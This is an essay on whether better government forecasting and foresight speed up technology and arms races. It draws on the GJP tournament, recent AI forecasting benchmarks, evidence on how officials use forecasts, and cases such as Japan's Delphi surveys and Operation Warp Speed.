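# Does Better Government Forecasting Speed Up Technology and Arms Races?

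## The question and where it comes from

Government forecasting means assigning probabilities to future events that matter to policy and later checking how accurate the forecasts were. Better forecasts, and better use of them, could help a government prevent wars and epidemics. They could also help it build powerful technologies sooner and get ahead of other countries, which might then race to catch up. People concerned with the long-run future have asked since at least 2013 whether the harm from faster technology and such races could outweigh the benefits.

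The doubt appears in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, an essay that Brian Tomasik began in October 2013 and revised until December 2015. Tomasik was looking for ways to make society think harder before it builds very powerful tools, especially artificial intelligence. Under the heading "Improved public-policy epistemology??", the essay lists some proposals from Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk: forecasting tournaments, in which people compete to make the most accurate predictions; science courts, in which experts argue a disputed factual question before a panel of judges; and prediction markets, in which people bet on events.

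In a three-sentence answer, Tomasik says the proposals would indirectly speed up technology, which counts against them, and asks whether they could accelerate arms races if militaries used them. Tomasik adds that even if the proposals did good overall, they might be less valuable to someone mainly concerned with suffering than philosophical work that encourages compassion. In the PDF version, Tomasik asks about use by "a single national government" instead of by militaries, so the worry becomes whether only one country has the tools, rather than who holds them.

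### The case on each side

Shulman had made the suggestion in Peter Hurford's 2013 thread *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, which concerned the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small organisation working on the safety of very capable AI. Shulman thought donors should compare MIRI with other uses of their money, including better official forecasting. He borrowed a premise from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, whom he read as saying that MIRI's work matters mostly because major institutions will be "collectively foolish or ignorant" about AI. If that is right, making those institutions less foolish would address the underlying problem, and it should help with other dangers as well.

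Shulman also asked whether someone in 1960 should prefer ten smart people working on safe AI until 1980, or a billion dollars, a large movement, and prediction markets and science courts to make the evidence clear, all starting in 1990. The comparison favours building the capacity to see and act before anyone knows exactly what will need doing. Yudkowsky wanted both, and complained that the alternatives to direct work on AI safety relied on someone else performing a miracle. Another participant in the thread objected that the dangerous ignorance was about how to make AI safe, not about AI in general. This objection has some force against Shulman, because a government that learns only that a powerful technology is close has a reason to build it first.

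Tomasik's own argument against speed is that it leaves people less time to build carefully and to improve their beliefs and institutions. Developers in a race feel pressure to produce something that can win, even if it is much worse than what they wanted to build, and they skip precautions. Tomasik also imagines people in the Middle Ages coming close to building general AI. Their beliefs and institutions would have improved quickly along the way, but less than ours have over the centuries since.

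Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, had given a more mechanical version of the argument a few months earlier ("FAI" stands for friendly AI, meaning AI that is safe and benevolent). Yudkowsky assumed that safety research requires hard insights that must come one after another, while many teams working in parallel can build an unsafe system. If so, extra people and money speed up unsafe AI more than safe AI, and slower growth leaves more time for safety research. Yudkowsky would have preferred a deadline of 2055 to one of 2035. One reader objected that institutions such as peer review already let researchers divide up work that looks sequential. Another feared that a stagnant society would grow bitter and cutthroat, making it a bad setting in which to build anything dangerous.

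Tomasik concedes that some technologies spread wisdom, as the internet did by making Wikipedia possible, and that a richer world trades more and tends to be more democratic and stable. He also accepts that waiting is risky, because relations between the United States and China might get worse in the meantime. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay also quotes a comment on Yudkowsky's post, which argues that research is such a small part of the world economy that almost any other influence on it can outweigh the effect of economic growth. A new cold war would slow growth but still speed up research with military uses. If so, a forecast that prevents a confrontation might delay dangerous technology more than better planning speeds it up, and Shulman's proposals would then do more good than harm by Tomasik's own criteria.

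Tomasik is fairly relaxed about national advantage. If the United States slowed its technological growth and China did not, Tomasik guesses that this would matter little next to the pace of the world as a whole, because most civilian technology crosses borders anyway. In military technology, however, the United States tends to set the pace, and slower American progress would probably reduce the pressure on other countries. The arms-race worry follows from the same reasoning, since an American military that chose its research projects more shrewdly would increase that pressure. Tomasik also warns against "selective reflectiveness", in which careful people slow down, careless people do not, and the careless win. Tomasik hopes instead for more reflection in all countries at once, which no single government's forecasting office can supply.

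### Forecasts, scores and markets

A probability forecast gives the numerical chance that a clearly defined event will happen by a set date, such as a 70 per cent chance that two warring countries will sign a ceasefire before 1 July. According to MITRE's *Improving Intelligence Analysis* (2023), intelligence analysts mostly call events "likely" or "unlikely" instead, which leaves readers room to disagree about what they meant, and their agencies do not routinely collect old forecasts and compare them with what happened.

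Numbers make scoring possible. The usual measure is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For a yes-or-no question it is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The analyst who said 70 per cent scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the countries sign and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if they don't. Lower is better. Over many questions the scores average out to

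B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where N is the number of questions. A perfect forecaster gets 0, someone who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong gets 1. (Brier's original formula adds up the errors on "yes" and on "no", which doubles all these figures, so scores from different studies are not always comparable.)

Overstating confidence worsens an analyst's expected score under this rule, where lower is better. An analyst who believes there is a 70 per cent chance and reports it has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Claiming certainty raises that to 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 the analyst would get by admitting ignorance and saying 50 per cent.

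A forecasting tournament applies such a score to many people answering the same questions. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes it as a competition on equal terms that reveals which people or algorithms produce the more accurate probabilities on which topics. The tournament Shulman had in mind was run from 2011 to 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. Five teams and a control group answered hundreds of questions, generally about geopolitical events more than a month away (Kokotajlo, 2019, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*). Such questions resolve soon enough for people to learn from their mistakes, but questions about the gravest dangers take too long. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock,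 2022) concludes that ordinary tournaments are a poor fit for forecasting those dangers.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs. Suppose a contract pays one dollar if a vaccine wins approval this year, and it sells for 30 cents. Traders are putting the chance of approval at roughly 30 per cent. Someone who thinks the chance is 50 per cent expects to make 20 cents on each contract, so they buy, which pushes the price up.

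The promoters of these tools have advertised some of the effects that worry Tomasik. Hanson (1990), in *Could Gambling Save Science*, argued that universities reward being popular over being right, which may slow science down, and proposed betting markets on scientific questions as a remedy. IARPA later paid for markets on technology itself through *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)*, which aimed to predict scientific and technical milestones by pooling the judgements of many experts. For *Geopolitical Forecasting Challenge 2*, a public contest with $250,000 in prizes, the agency promised "greater strategic advantages" from progress in the science of forecasting. This promotional language shows that the promoters wanted these effects, but it is weak evidence that anything arrived earlier or that any country pulled ahead.

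### Longer views, and two kinds of race

Governments also look ahead without scoring their predictions. Strategic foresight is the structured study of several possible futures, usually over decades and often without probabilities. A water ministry might describe three versions of 2050, one with severe drought, one with mass migration to the coast and one with cheap desalination, and ask whether a planned dam would be worth building in each. The ministry can learn that its plan is bad even if none of the three futures happens.

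Net assessment is a long-range comparison of a country's military strengths and weaknesses with those of its rivals. An assessor comparing a navy of sixty submarines with one of forty would ask how noisy the boats are, how far they must sail to reach the likely battlefield, how well the crews train, and what each side can afford to build in twenty years. The assessor might find that the smaller fleet has the advantage.

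How a government responds to such a finding depends on the kind of competition it is in. Two countries that already have long-range missiles may race to build more of them. If one builds 1,100 and the other 1,000, the country that is behind still has 1,000 missiles and can add more next year. In a technology race, countries compete to be first to develop something that nobody has yet, as when wartime governments feared that an enemy would get the atomic bomb before them. Coming second can mean having no weapon at all during the months that matter, so the temptation to cut corners is greater. Shulman co-wrote a formal model of this kind of race.

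### Differential progress

Tomasik's title refers to an idea that supplies the dispute's usual terms. In *Existential Risks*, a paper on threats to humanity's survival and future potential, Bostrom (2002) argued that bans on profitable technologies tend to be evaded, but that people can influence the order in which technologies arrive. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. For example, vaccines and sensors should come before biological weapons. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon widened the idea from technology to intellectual progress in general, including philosophy and the science of AI safety. The broadest term, "differential progress", means making faster progress on whatever reduces risk than on whatever increases it.

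Bostrom's paper leans towards Shulman's answer on where government forecasting falls. It recommends vigorous work on technologies that "make us smarter individually and collectively", arguing that they help against many threats. It also sees value in national advantage. It treats a development that helps attack and defence equally as neutral for security in general, but welcome if it comes from a country "we identify as responsible", because it widens that country's lead over potential enemies. This is unlikely to reassure a rival government, which may also identify itself as responsible.

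Telling safe technologies from dangerous ones is also harder than the definition suggests. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed in the 1980s. It looks purely defensive, but many analysts argued that a country protected by a shield would have less to fear from retaliation and so might be more willing to strike first. Nielsen found that well-informed people often disagree about whether a technology is defensive or offensive, even though each side thinks the answer is obvious. Nielsen mentions prediction markets as one possible aid to judgement, so a forecasting tool suspected of speeding up races might also help to identify dangerous technologies.

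### From a forecast to its consequences

Tomasik did not spell out how a forecast would lead to an arms race. The argument needs several steps:

1. A government obtains a better forecast.
2. Officials change a decision because of it.
3. The new decision brings a technology sooner.
4. The country gains a strategic lead, meaning an advantage large and lasting enough to change its power relative to its rivals.
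5. A rival responds, by racing or by holding back.
6. People end up better or worse off, and the risk of catastrophe rises or falls.

Each link can fail or have the opposite effect. Suppose a government's analysts raise from 20 to 60 per cent their estimate of the chance that a computer able to break today's encryption will exist within ten years. They may be wrong. If they are right, the minister may ignore them, or may spend the money on stronger encryption instead of on the computer, which brings better protection sooner without speeding up the computer. If the analysts had lowered their estimate, the government might have cancelled its programme, and the computer would have arrived later. A country that gains a lead may lose it within a year if its designs leak. A rival may give up if it believes it is too far behind to catch up, or slow down if it discovers that nobody else is racing.

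The last step depends on a distinction that Nick Beckstead drew in 2013 and that the EA Forum's *Speeding up development* summarises. An action can bring forward developments that were coming anyway, or it can change the direction the world is heading. Getting a medicine five years early saves the people who would have died in that time, but a weapon developed five years early may arrive before a treaty that would otherwise have been in place. The direction also depends on the government's goals, which is why people dispute whether to improve institutions regardless of what those goals are.

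Multiplying the probabilities of these steps can understate the chance of a race, because a race can start without all of them. If each of the first five had an even chance, given the ones before it, the probability of all five would be about 3 per cent. But a rival that merely hears of a successful forecasting programme, and assumes that new weapons will follow, can start racing at step 1. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post multiplied in this way to argue against the claim that slower growth is safer, and put the probability that all its assumptions hold below 1 per cent. Yudkowsky replied that almost anything, even a moon landing, can be made to look impossible by listing supposedly necessary steps and leaving out the other routes to the same end.

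## How good government forecasts are and whether officials use them

The first two steps, from a better forecast to a changed decision, are well documented. IARPA's tournament measured how much forecasts could improve, but American intelligence agencies used very few of the results in the years that followed. AI has since matched the best human forecasters at a small fraction of the cost, so a shortage of good forecasts is no longer the main problem.

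### The tournament

Philip Tetlock and colleagues recall an earlier study in which he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 political experts, who had trouble beating even simple statistical models. The experts had little reason to try hard, since he had promised them anonymity and there was nothing to win. IARPA later set up a contest in which each university team could recruit, train and combine forecasters however it liked, and the intelligence agencies chose the questions. According to *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, a chapter by members of the winning team, one question from September 2011 was who would be inaugurated as president of Russia the following year. Others concerned oil prices and clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea.

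The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the competition with thousands of volunteers who made over a million forecasts. The project randomly assigned volunteers to different working conditions to test which methods helped. Training people to avoid common biases and to start from base rates (how often similar events have happened before) improved accuracy by about 10 per cent. Forecasters working in teams or prediction markets were also about 10 per cent more accurate than those working alone. Tetlock and colleagues attribute about a tenth of the project's advantage over its rivals to recruiting and keeping better forecasters. The largest gain, 35 per cent over a plain average, came from how the project combined individual forecasts.

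It gave more weight to its best forecasters, and it pushed the crowd's average away from 50 per cent. The second adjustment makes sense because forecasters often hold different pieces of evidence. If five people each have a separate reason to think a ceasefire is 70 per cent likely, someone who knew all five reasons would be more confident than any of them. A simple version replaces the average p with

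pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ),

where a is greater than 1. With a = 2, an average of 70 per cent becomes 84 per cent. If the ceasefire happens, the Brier score improves from 0.09 to 0.02. If it doesn't, the score worsens from 0.49 to 0.71, so the method helps only when the crowd is too cautious to begin with.

Each year the project also picked the top 2 per cent of its forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them in teams of twelve. Their accuracy stayed above average, although some experts had predicted that they had just been lucky and would fall back. In the second year, their combined forecasts beat the targets that IARPA had set for the fourth.

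Overall, the project's best method beat the average of untrained volunteers working alone by 60 per cent, and the other teams by 40 per cent. It was on the right side of 50 per cent in 86.2 per cent of its daily forecasts, but that figure is less impressive than it looks because it includes forecasts from a question's final days, when the answer may already have been obvious. The 60 per cent figure is also a comparison with untrained volunteers, not intelligence analysts. The best evidence on how forecasts compare with analysts' work comes from a second IARPA project, a prediction market on the agencies' classified network. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, report that the market was more accurate than traditional intelligence reports, and that the tournament's forecasts were more accurate than the market's.

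The forecasts that showed this skill covered at most the next several months, according to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021), but a decision to build a submarine or a vaccine factory has consequences for decades.

### AI draws level

AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters on questions of this kind. The main evidence is ForecastBench, an ongoing contest that takes half its questions from data series such as share prices and half from forecasting sites and prediction markets. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, found several systems statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning.

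Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports scores on the contest's index, where 100 is perfect foresight and always answering 50 per cent scores 50. Superforecasters score 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and general-purpose language models a little over 61. The index is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the Brier score adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, so 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.10, which is much better than guessing but far from perfect.

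Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the tournament and sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast* because the human scores date from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. Teams that discuss and revise would probably do better. But the forecasting website Metaculus avoided the problem of old scores by giving ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots the same questions at the same time. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots' combined forecast trailed the professionals' by 20 points per question. In spring 2026 it trailed by 1.25 points over 99 questions, and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, puts the latest gap at 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

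Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest for people and machines. A bot from the company Preseen came third in spring 2026, and on 20 August bots held five of the top ten places in the summer contest, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches and gives them less weight than head-to-head tests.

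A more serious doubt is that much of the systems' skill may come from market prices. ForecastBench provides the current market price for many questions, and a system can score respectably by repeating it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market price and found that 442 were significantly worse. After correcting for the number of tests, none was demonstrably better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, but the superforecasters had also seen the prices. ForecastBench's own basic models, which lack the research tools of the specialised systems, scored 68.1 on market questions with the price and 51.5 without it.

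Governments need forecasts on questions that have no public betting market, such as the range of a rival's secret missile. The best AI systems seem to add information that market prices lack. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that its system was less accurate than heavily traded prediction markets, but that combining the two was more accurate than the markets alone. It is much less clear how well such systems do on questions without a market price.

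### "If we do X, will Y follow?"

Ministers usually need to know what would happen if they acted, not only whether something will happen. This calls for a conditional forecast, and people easily confuse two kinds. Suppose forecasters correctly say that war is more likely if a government imposes sanctions. Governments tend to impose sanctions when relations are already bad, so the forecast could be right even if sanctions don't cause wars. Statisticians write this forecast as P(war | sanctions) and the one the minister wants as P(war | do(sanctions)), where "do" means that someone intervenes to impose them.

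Markets and tournaments have trouble answering the causal question because history happens only once. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *ForecastBench-Sim* by using simulated worlds. In one experiment, they paused eight games of a strategy game similar to *Civilization*, replayed each from the same point 1,000 times, and counted how often different events happened. They then asked 24 AI models for forecasts, revealed one true fact about the later game, and asked again. Where the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction between 86 and 94 per cent of the time. But they misjudged how far to move them, so on average the new forecasts were no better than the old ones. No model beat a crude baseline that used averages from other games and ignored the new fact.

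The models did better when the researchers asked about an intervention. In a simulated epidemic, all 23 models compared predicted infections after a vaccination campaign better than a baseline that left out the vaccine. Without vaccination, though, only 7 of 24 beat a standard set of epidemic equations that any health ministry could run. Lee and colleagues used the lowest reasoning setting available, so these results probably understate what the models can do at a higher setting.

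The most hopeful evidence comes from real policy experiments. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave AI models the published plans of economics trials and asked them to predict the results. The study used only trials whose findings came out after the models' training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for always predicting the average effect found in the other papers. On a school test with a standard deviation of 100 points, that is an error of about 5 points instead of 8. The models also gave wider ranges for effects that were harder to predict.

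A minister choosing between two ways of encouraging school attendance could use forecasts this good. It's less obvious that they help with sanctions, treaties or weapons. Nearly all of Vivalt's trials were randomised, and they had a detailed plan and an outcome measurable soon afterwards, but nobody can run a randomised trial of a nuclear doctrine. Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that specialists still think AI is worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions in general. One proposed remedy is to have the AI forecast every combination of the relevant conditions and compare the cases that differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human team but feasible for an AI. At least one company does something similar, but nobody has yet measured how well it works.

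### Far-off and unlikely events

Forecasting is harder over long horizons. In the strategy game, the models' average error on numerical questions was more than twice as large 150 turns ahead as it was 30 turns ahead. At 150 turns, outcomes exceeded the models' 75th-percentile forecast 56 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected if the forecasts were well calibrated, largely because the models expected too little growth. Lee and colleagues found the same mistake in forecasts of historical measles cases in the United States.

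The models also overestimated the probability of rare events. In a city-building game, the true probability of these events averaged 1.5 per cent, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5 to 30 per cent. All the models overestimated, though the more capable ones did so by less. A defence ministry with the same bias would prepare for an unlikely attack as though it were fairly likely, which could contribute to an arms race.

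Forecasters have erred in the opposite direction about AI itself. Alexander writes that leading human and machine forecasters have underestimated AI's progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes, by the end of the year, and it solved one. A single surprise of this kind would prove little, but the forecasts have repeatedly been too low.

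### A forecast for eight dollars

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) compares three forecasts of the chance that Americans' rate of colds and similar infections will halve by 2040. An AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch estimated 7 per cent, Preseen's system estimated 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster estimated between 5 and 10 per cent. The FutureSearch forecast cited 212 sources, took five minutes and cost $8, whereas Alexander estimates that a team of superforecasters would take weeks and charge thousands of dollars. The agreement between the forecasts suggests that AI can replace a human forecaster on such a question, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are right, since all three may have relied on the same evidence.

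The American agencies' market needed a classified platform, ten years of funding and 4,300 participants. Few countries could have copied any advantage in foresight it gave the United States. Anyone can now buy something comparable, and Alexander thinks general-purpose models are only about six months behind the specialised systems. A small country with no forecasting programme gains the most from this, while a large country can expect its rivals to forecast about as well as it does.

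Some advantages remain. An agency with good spies can give a model information that nobody else has. It would need to run the model on its own network, because a commercial supplier would learn from the agency's questions what the government is worried about. It also needs people who know what to ask. Once everyone can buy the same forecasts, which governments use them matters more.

### Two citations a year

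The American intelligence agencies mostly didn't use the forecasts they collected. Their prediction market gathered about 190,000 forecasts between 2010 and 2020, but one official told Samotin and colleagues that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had cited the market in that time. None of the officials they interviewed knew of any attempt to put the tournament's polls into a finished report, although the agencies did circulate the Good Judgment Project's training material.

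Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals, from regional analysts to a national security adviser, and grouped their answers by the obstacle to using forecasts that each implied. Sixty per cent pointed to bureaucratic politics, 56 per cent to decision-makers' lack of interest in numerical probabilities, and 48 per cent to ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were. Only 8 per cent mentioned that the tools were hard to use, and 8 per cent that the tools' methods were opaque.

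The bureaucratic trouble began because no agency had the job of running the market. The National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the whole intelligence community, took it on and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA would not run a permanent service because its task is research, and the money ran out in 2020. One official said, "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible." Analysts also had personal reasons to stay away. A market gives junior analysts' opinions the same standing as senior analysts', and scored forecasts leave a record of who was wrong.

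One official explained the lack of interest by arguing that most important decisions do not depend on whether a risk is 20 or 40 per cent. That is sometimes true. A government that would evacuate an embassy at any risk above 10 per cent would do so in both cases, but one that would wait until the risk reached 30 per cent would evacuate only at 40. Still, officials often don't know what to do with a probability alone. De Neufville argues that decision-makers need to know why an event is likely and what would make it less so, and that AI can answer such follow-up questions quickly enough to be useful. Harford sees a drawback in this, because experts and officials learn a good deal from working through possible futures together, and they lose that if they are only given the answer.

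So AI could make officials more interested in forecasts, but it would do little for an analyst who is afraid of being scored. The people Samotin and colleagues interviewed had more faith in a patron senior enough to request forecasts and pay for them. Sixty per cent also wanted to require analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them, though others feared this would become a formality. The interviews are weak evidence about causes, because they record what people believed had gone wrong, and the researchers found most of those people through earlier forecasting projects.

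Governments have kept trying to use forecasting platforms. British intelligence assessors opened an internal one, Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020, and *The Economist* reported a year later that 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts on it. That count shows participation, but not whether the forecasts changed any minister's decisions. In the United States, the RAND Forecasting Initiative runs a public platform that supplies some of ForecastBench's questions.

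Field experiments can show whether information changes what officials do, though the best ones tested research findings instead of forecasts. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Jonas Hjort and colleagues worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and changed their beliefs when they heard them. The researchers also told some mayors, chosen at random, about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This raised the share of municipalities that sent such letters by 10 percentage points. Telling the mayors took very little effort and changed what their governments did, but the advice was cheap to follow and promised more revenue.

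American cities were less likely to act on evidence, even when it came from their own trials. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed 30 cities that had run 73 trials of changes to the letters and messages they send residents. The cities later adopted the tested change in 27 per cent of cases. The strength of the evidence made little difference. Adoption depended mainly on whether the city had been sending that kind of message before the trial. Cities adopted 67 per cent of changes to existing messages, but only 12 per cent when the message was new. An improved letter replaced the old one, whereas a new one needed staff and money. The classified market had the same difficulty, since no existing report had a place for its forecasts.

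### Which decisions could change

On this record, crowd forecasting in American intelligence can't have prevented many disasters or started many technology or arms races, because so little of it reached anyone who could do either. That could change quickly if a president asked to see a forecast every morning, and forecasts could then do more to prevent disasters or to start races.

The limits on accuracy will probably last longer, and they weaken the worry more than the hope of preventing ordinary crises. Forecasters have shown they can answer the kind of question that matters in such crises, such as whether a neighbouring government will fall by the summer. But an official choosing between two weapons programmes needs long-range, causal forecasts of what each would achieve in fifteen years and how rivals would respond. The evidence of skill is weakest for forecasts of this kind about technology.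 Shulman's larger hope, that wiser institutions would handle powerful AI better, faces the same difficulty, because those institutions would have to anticipate progress that the best forecasters keep underestimating.

Vivalt's trials suggest the opposite. If a model can predict an experiment's result from the plan, a research agency can skip experiments with predictable results and spend the money on more ambitious ones. That could speed up research even if ministers never read forecasts.

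## How better analysis speeds up or slows down technology

Research agencies were choosing between projects long before AI could predict the results of experiments. About every five years since 1971, Japan has asked experts which technologies will arrive over the next thirty years, and several European governments have run similar programmes. These programmes have shifted some research money, but there is little proof that they made any technology arrive sooner. Governments more clearly sped up technology when they already knew what they wanted and either started building early or promised to buy the result. Analysis has also helped stop technologies, including an American supersonic airliner.

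### Choosing what to fund

Japan's surveys use the Delphi method. Experts fill in a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers, and fill it in again, which tends to bring their views closer together. The first survey covered 644 topics, including a worldwide network for booking travel and hotels, which the experts expected by 1980. By 1992 the number of topics had grown to 1,149.

Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that about 70 per cent of the topics in the first five surveys had at least partly come true. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), by the Institute for Future Engineering, a Japanese research foundation, found that 28 per cent of the first survey's topics had fully come true after twenty years, compared with only 10 per cent for the fifth survey. Part of the decline may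 be because the later surveys asked more often about widespread use, which depends on society as well as on engineers. The institute's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) checked 1,596 topics, mostly from the two surveys after the fifth, and again found that about 70 per cent had at least partly come true.

These percentages don't show whether the experts got the dates right. Yokoo says the assessors did not compare predicted years with actual ones, because it is often hard to say exactly when a technology arrived. Some predictions were far off. Just before scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, the experts predicted that cloning livestock from body cells would be possible in 2015. They were too optimistic about stopping cancer from spreading. In 1977 they expected it by 1993, and in 2009 they expected it by 2023. Yokoo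 blames some of the surprises on the method, which reports the median answer and so hides a far-sighted minority.

The surveys also followed fashions in AI. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), in *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, searched them for topics that mention AI by name and found 13 in 1987, none in 2010 and 44 in 2025. Neural networks transformed image recognition two years after the 2010 survey. A ministry that took its priorities from that survey would have had little reason to fund AI just before this advance.

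Some governments take their priorities from foresight exercises. Harper (2013), in *Impact of technology foresight*, reviewed national programmes and found that South Korea had picked 200 technologies in 2008 and kept 90 of them as official priorities. Luxembourg used its exercise to direct research funding while planning to increase that funding sevenfold in eight years. In Germany and Hungary, changes of government delayed or shelved some of the results. Harper found that no evaluation had conclusively shown that foresight improved a country's innovation or competitiveness. One study did find that countries with stronger foresight programmes innovate more, but its author conceded that this does not establish cause. Wealth could explain the correlation, since innovative countries are often rich and rich countries can afford foresight programmes.

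Britain's experience suggests that government foresight may do more to protect against risks than to speed up technology. The country's first foresight programme, in the 1990s, aimed to link public science to wealth creation, and a review published by UK Parliament put the cost at over £6 million. According to Times Higher Education, the reviewers found that the programme influenced the research councils, which fund university science, but had little effect on other departments. After 2002 the programme turned to separate projects on particular problems. Dunleavy, Bastow and Tinkler (2008) compared eight of these projects in *The impact and value of the Foresight research programme* and found that those on flooding and obesity had the most impact. A project on uses of the electromagnetic spectrum had the least, and Harper describes it as the only one of these projects designed to find opportunities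 for innovation.

Civil servants told Dunleavy and colleagues that the flooding report had partly influenced the Treasury's decision to raise spending on flood risk to £800 million a year. The project on infectious diseases brought together government laboratories that then developed a handheld device for diagnosing plant and animal diseases. Bostrom's differential development recommends speeding up this kind of technology. The programme commissioned the review, and many of the people interviewed had worked on the projects, so the praise may be overstated. But that would not explain why the flooding project did so much better than the one on the electromagnetic spectrum.

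Studies of peer review test selection more directly, by checking whether reviewers can tell which projects will succeed. In *Big Names or Big Ideas*, Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) studied more than 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Among funded projects, a peer-review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations and 14 per cent fewer patents that built on the work. A 2016 reanalysis by Ferric Fang and colleagues found that the scores were poor at distinguishing between projects in the top fifth. The agency funds little outside that group, so better forecasts would have to distinguish excellent proposals from very good ones, which reviewers already struggle to do.

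More data does not always improve forecasts. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) tested forecasts of which technical capabilities would advance in each year from 2005 to 2023. In most years, a model that used only four measures of past advances did better than one that also used twenty indicators about products on the market. When the larger model gave an advance a high probability, that probability was usually too high.

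### Finding the bottleneck

A government can also speed up a technology by finding out what is delaying it. Erica Fuchs, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, gave an example in Federal News Network's *A call for disruptive change in how the government assesses technology*. American researchers need chip factories to try out new designs. The government was already subsidising factories, so it could require their owners to let researchers use them. This would cost the government little and could save the researchers a long wait.

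Fuchs led a one-year, $4 million pilot in which researchers from 13 universities practised critical-technology assessment, the study of which technologies a country most needs, how well it is doing in them and what would help. The pilot's report, the National Network for Critical Technology Assessment's *Securing America's Future* (2023), says that no mature field of this kind exists and that the United States lacks rigorous ways to estimate what an innovation is worth. It recommends a permanent body, staffed by programme managers on limited terms, to do such assessments quickly for Congress and the president.

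The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university science, has since made acceleration an explicit aim. It is giving five teams up to $51.4 million over five years to predict how technologies will develop and which investments would change that, so that decision-makers can "intentionally accelerate the development of key technologies". One team, at the University of Chicago, has an award until June 2029 and plans to train a language model on papers, patents and products in the order they appeared. According to NSF, the team will then use the model to run simulated experiments on how funding, competition and immigration affect technology. According to a description of another of the awards, published by HigherGov, the ability to predict which research will lead to successful applications "remains elusive".

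AI may make bottlenecks easier to find. *The Scientific Contribution Graph* (2026) tested language models on 2,000 technologies. For each one, the models ranked 100 earlier technologies by how much the new one depended on them. Recent models were improving quickly at this task. But researchers had already developed all 2,000 technologies, so the true prerequisites were on record. An agency planning a fusion reactor would not have such a record, and the missing piece might not have been invented yet.

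### Early starts and guaranteed markets

Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines, is the best-known case of a government paying to speed up a technology. A company normally waits for trial results before it builds a factory, because most vaccines fail and the factory would be wasted. The programme, launched in May 2020, paid for production to start during the trials. It also guaranteed a market, agreeing in July to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorised the vaccine. Regulators authorised it on 11 December, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, whereas earlier vaccines had usually taken about ten years.

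The programme backed six vaccines, two from each of three types, so it did not depend on predicting which one would work. If each had an independent 30 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success was 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88 per cent. Vaccines of the same type tend to fail together, so it made sense to spread the money over several types. American regulators had authorised three of the six by the end of February 2021. They never authorised AstraZeneca's, and Sanofi had to reformulate its vaccine after disappointing early results. The analysis that mattered compared the cost of a wasted factory with the cost of a longer pandemic. The pandemic was costing the world hundreds of billions of dollars a month, so even a small chance of ending it sooner was worth more than the factory.

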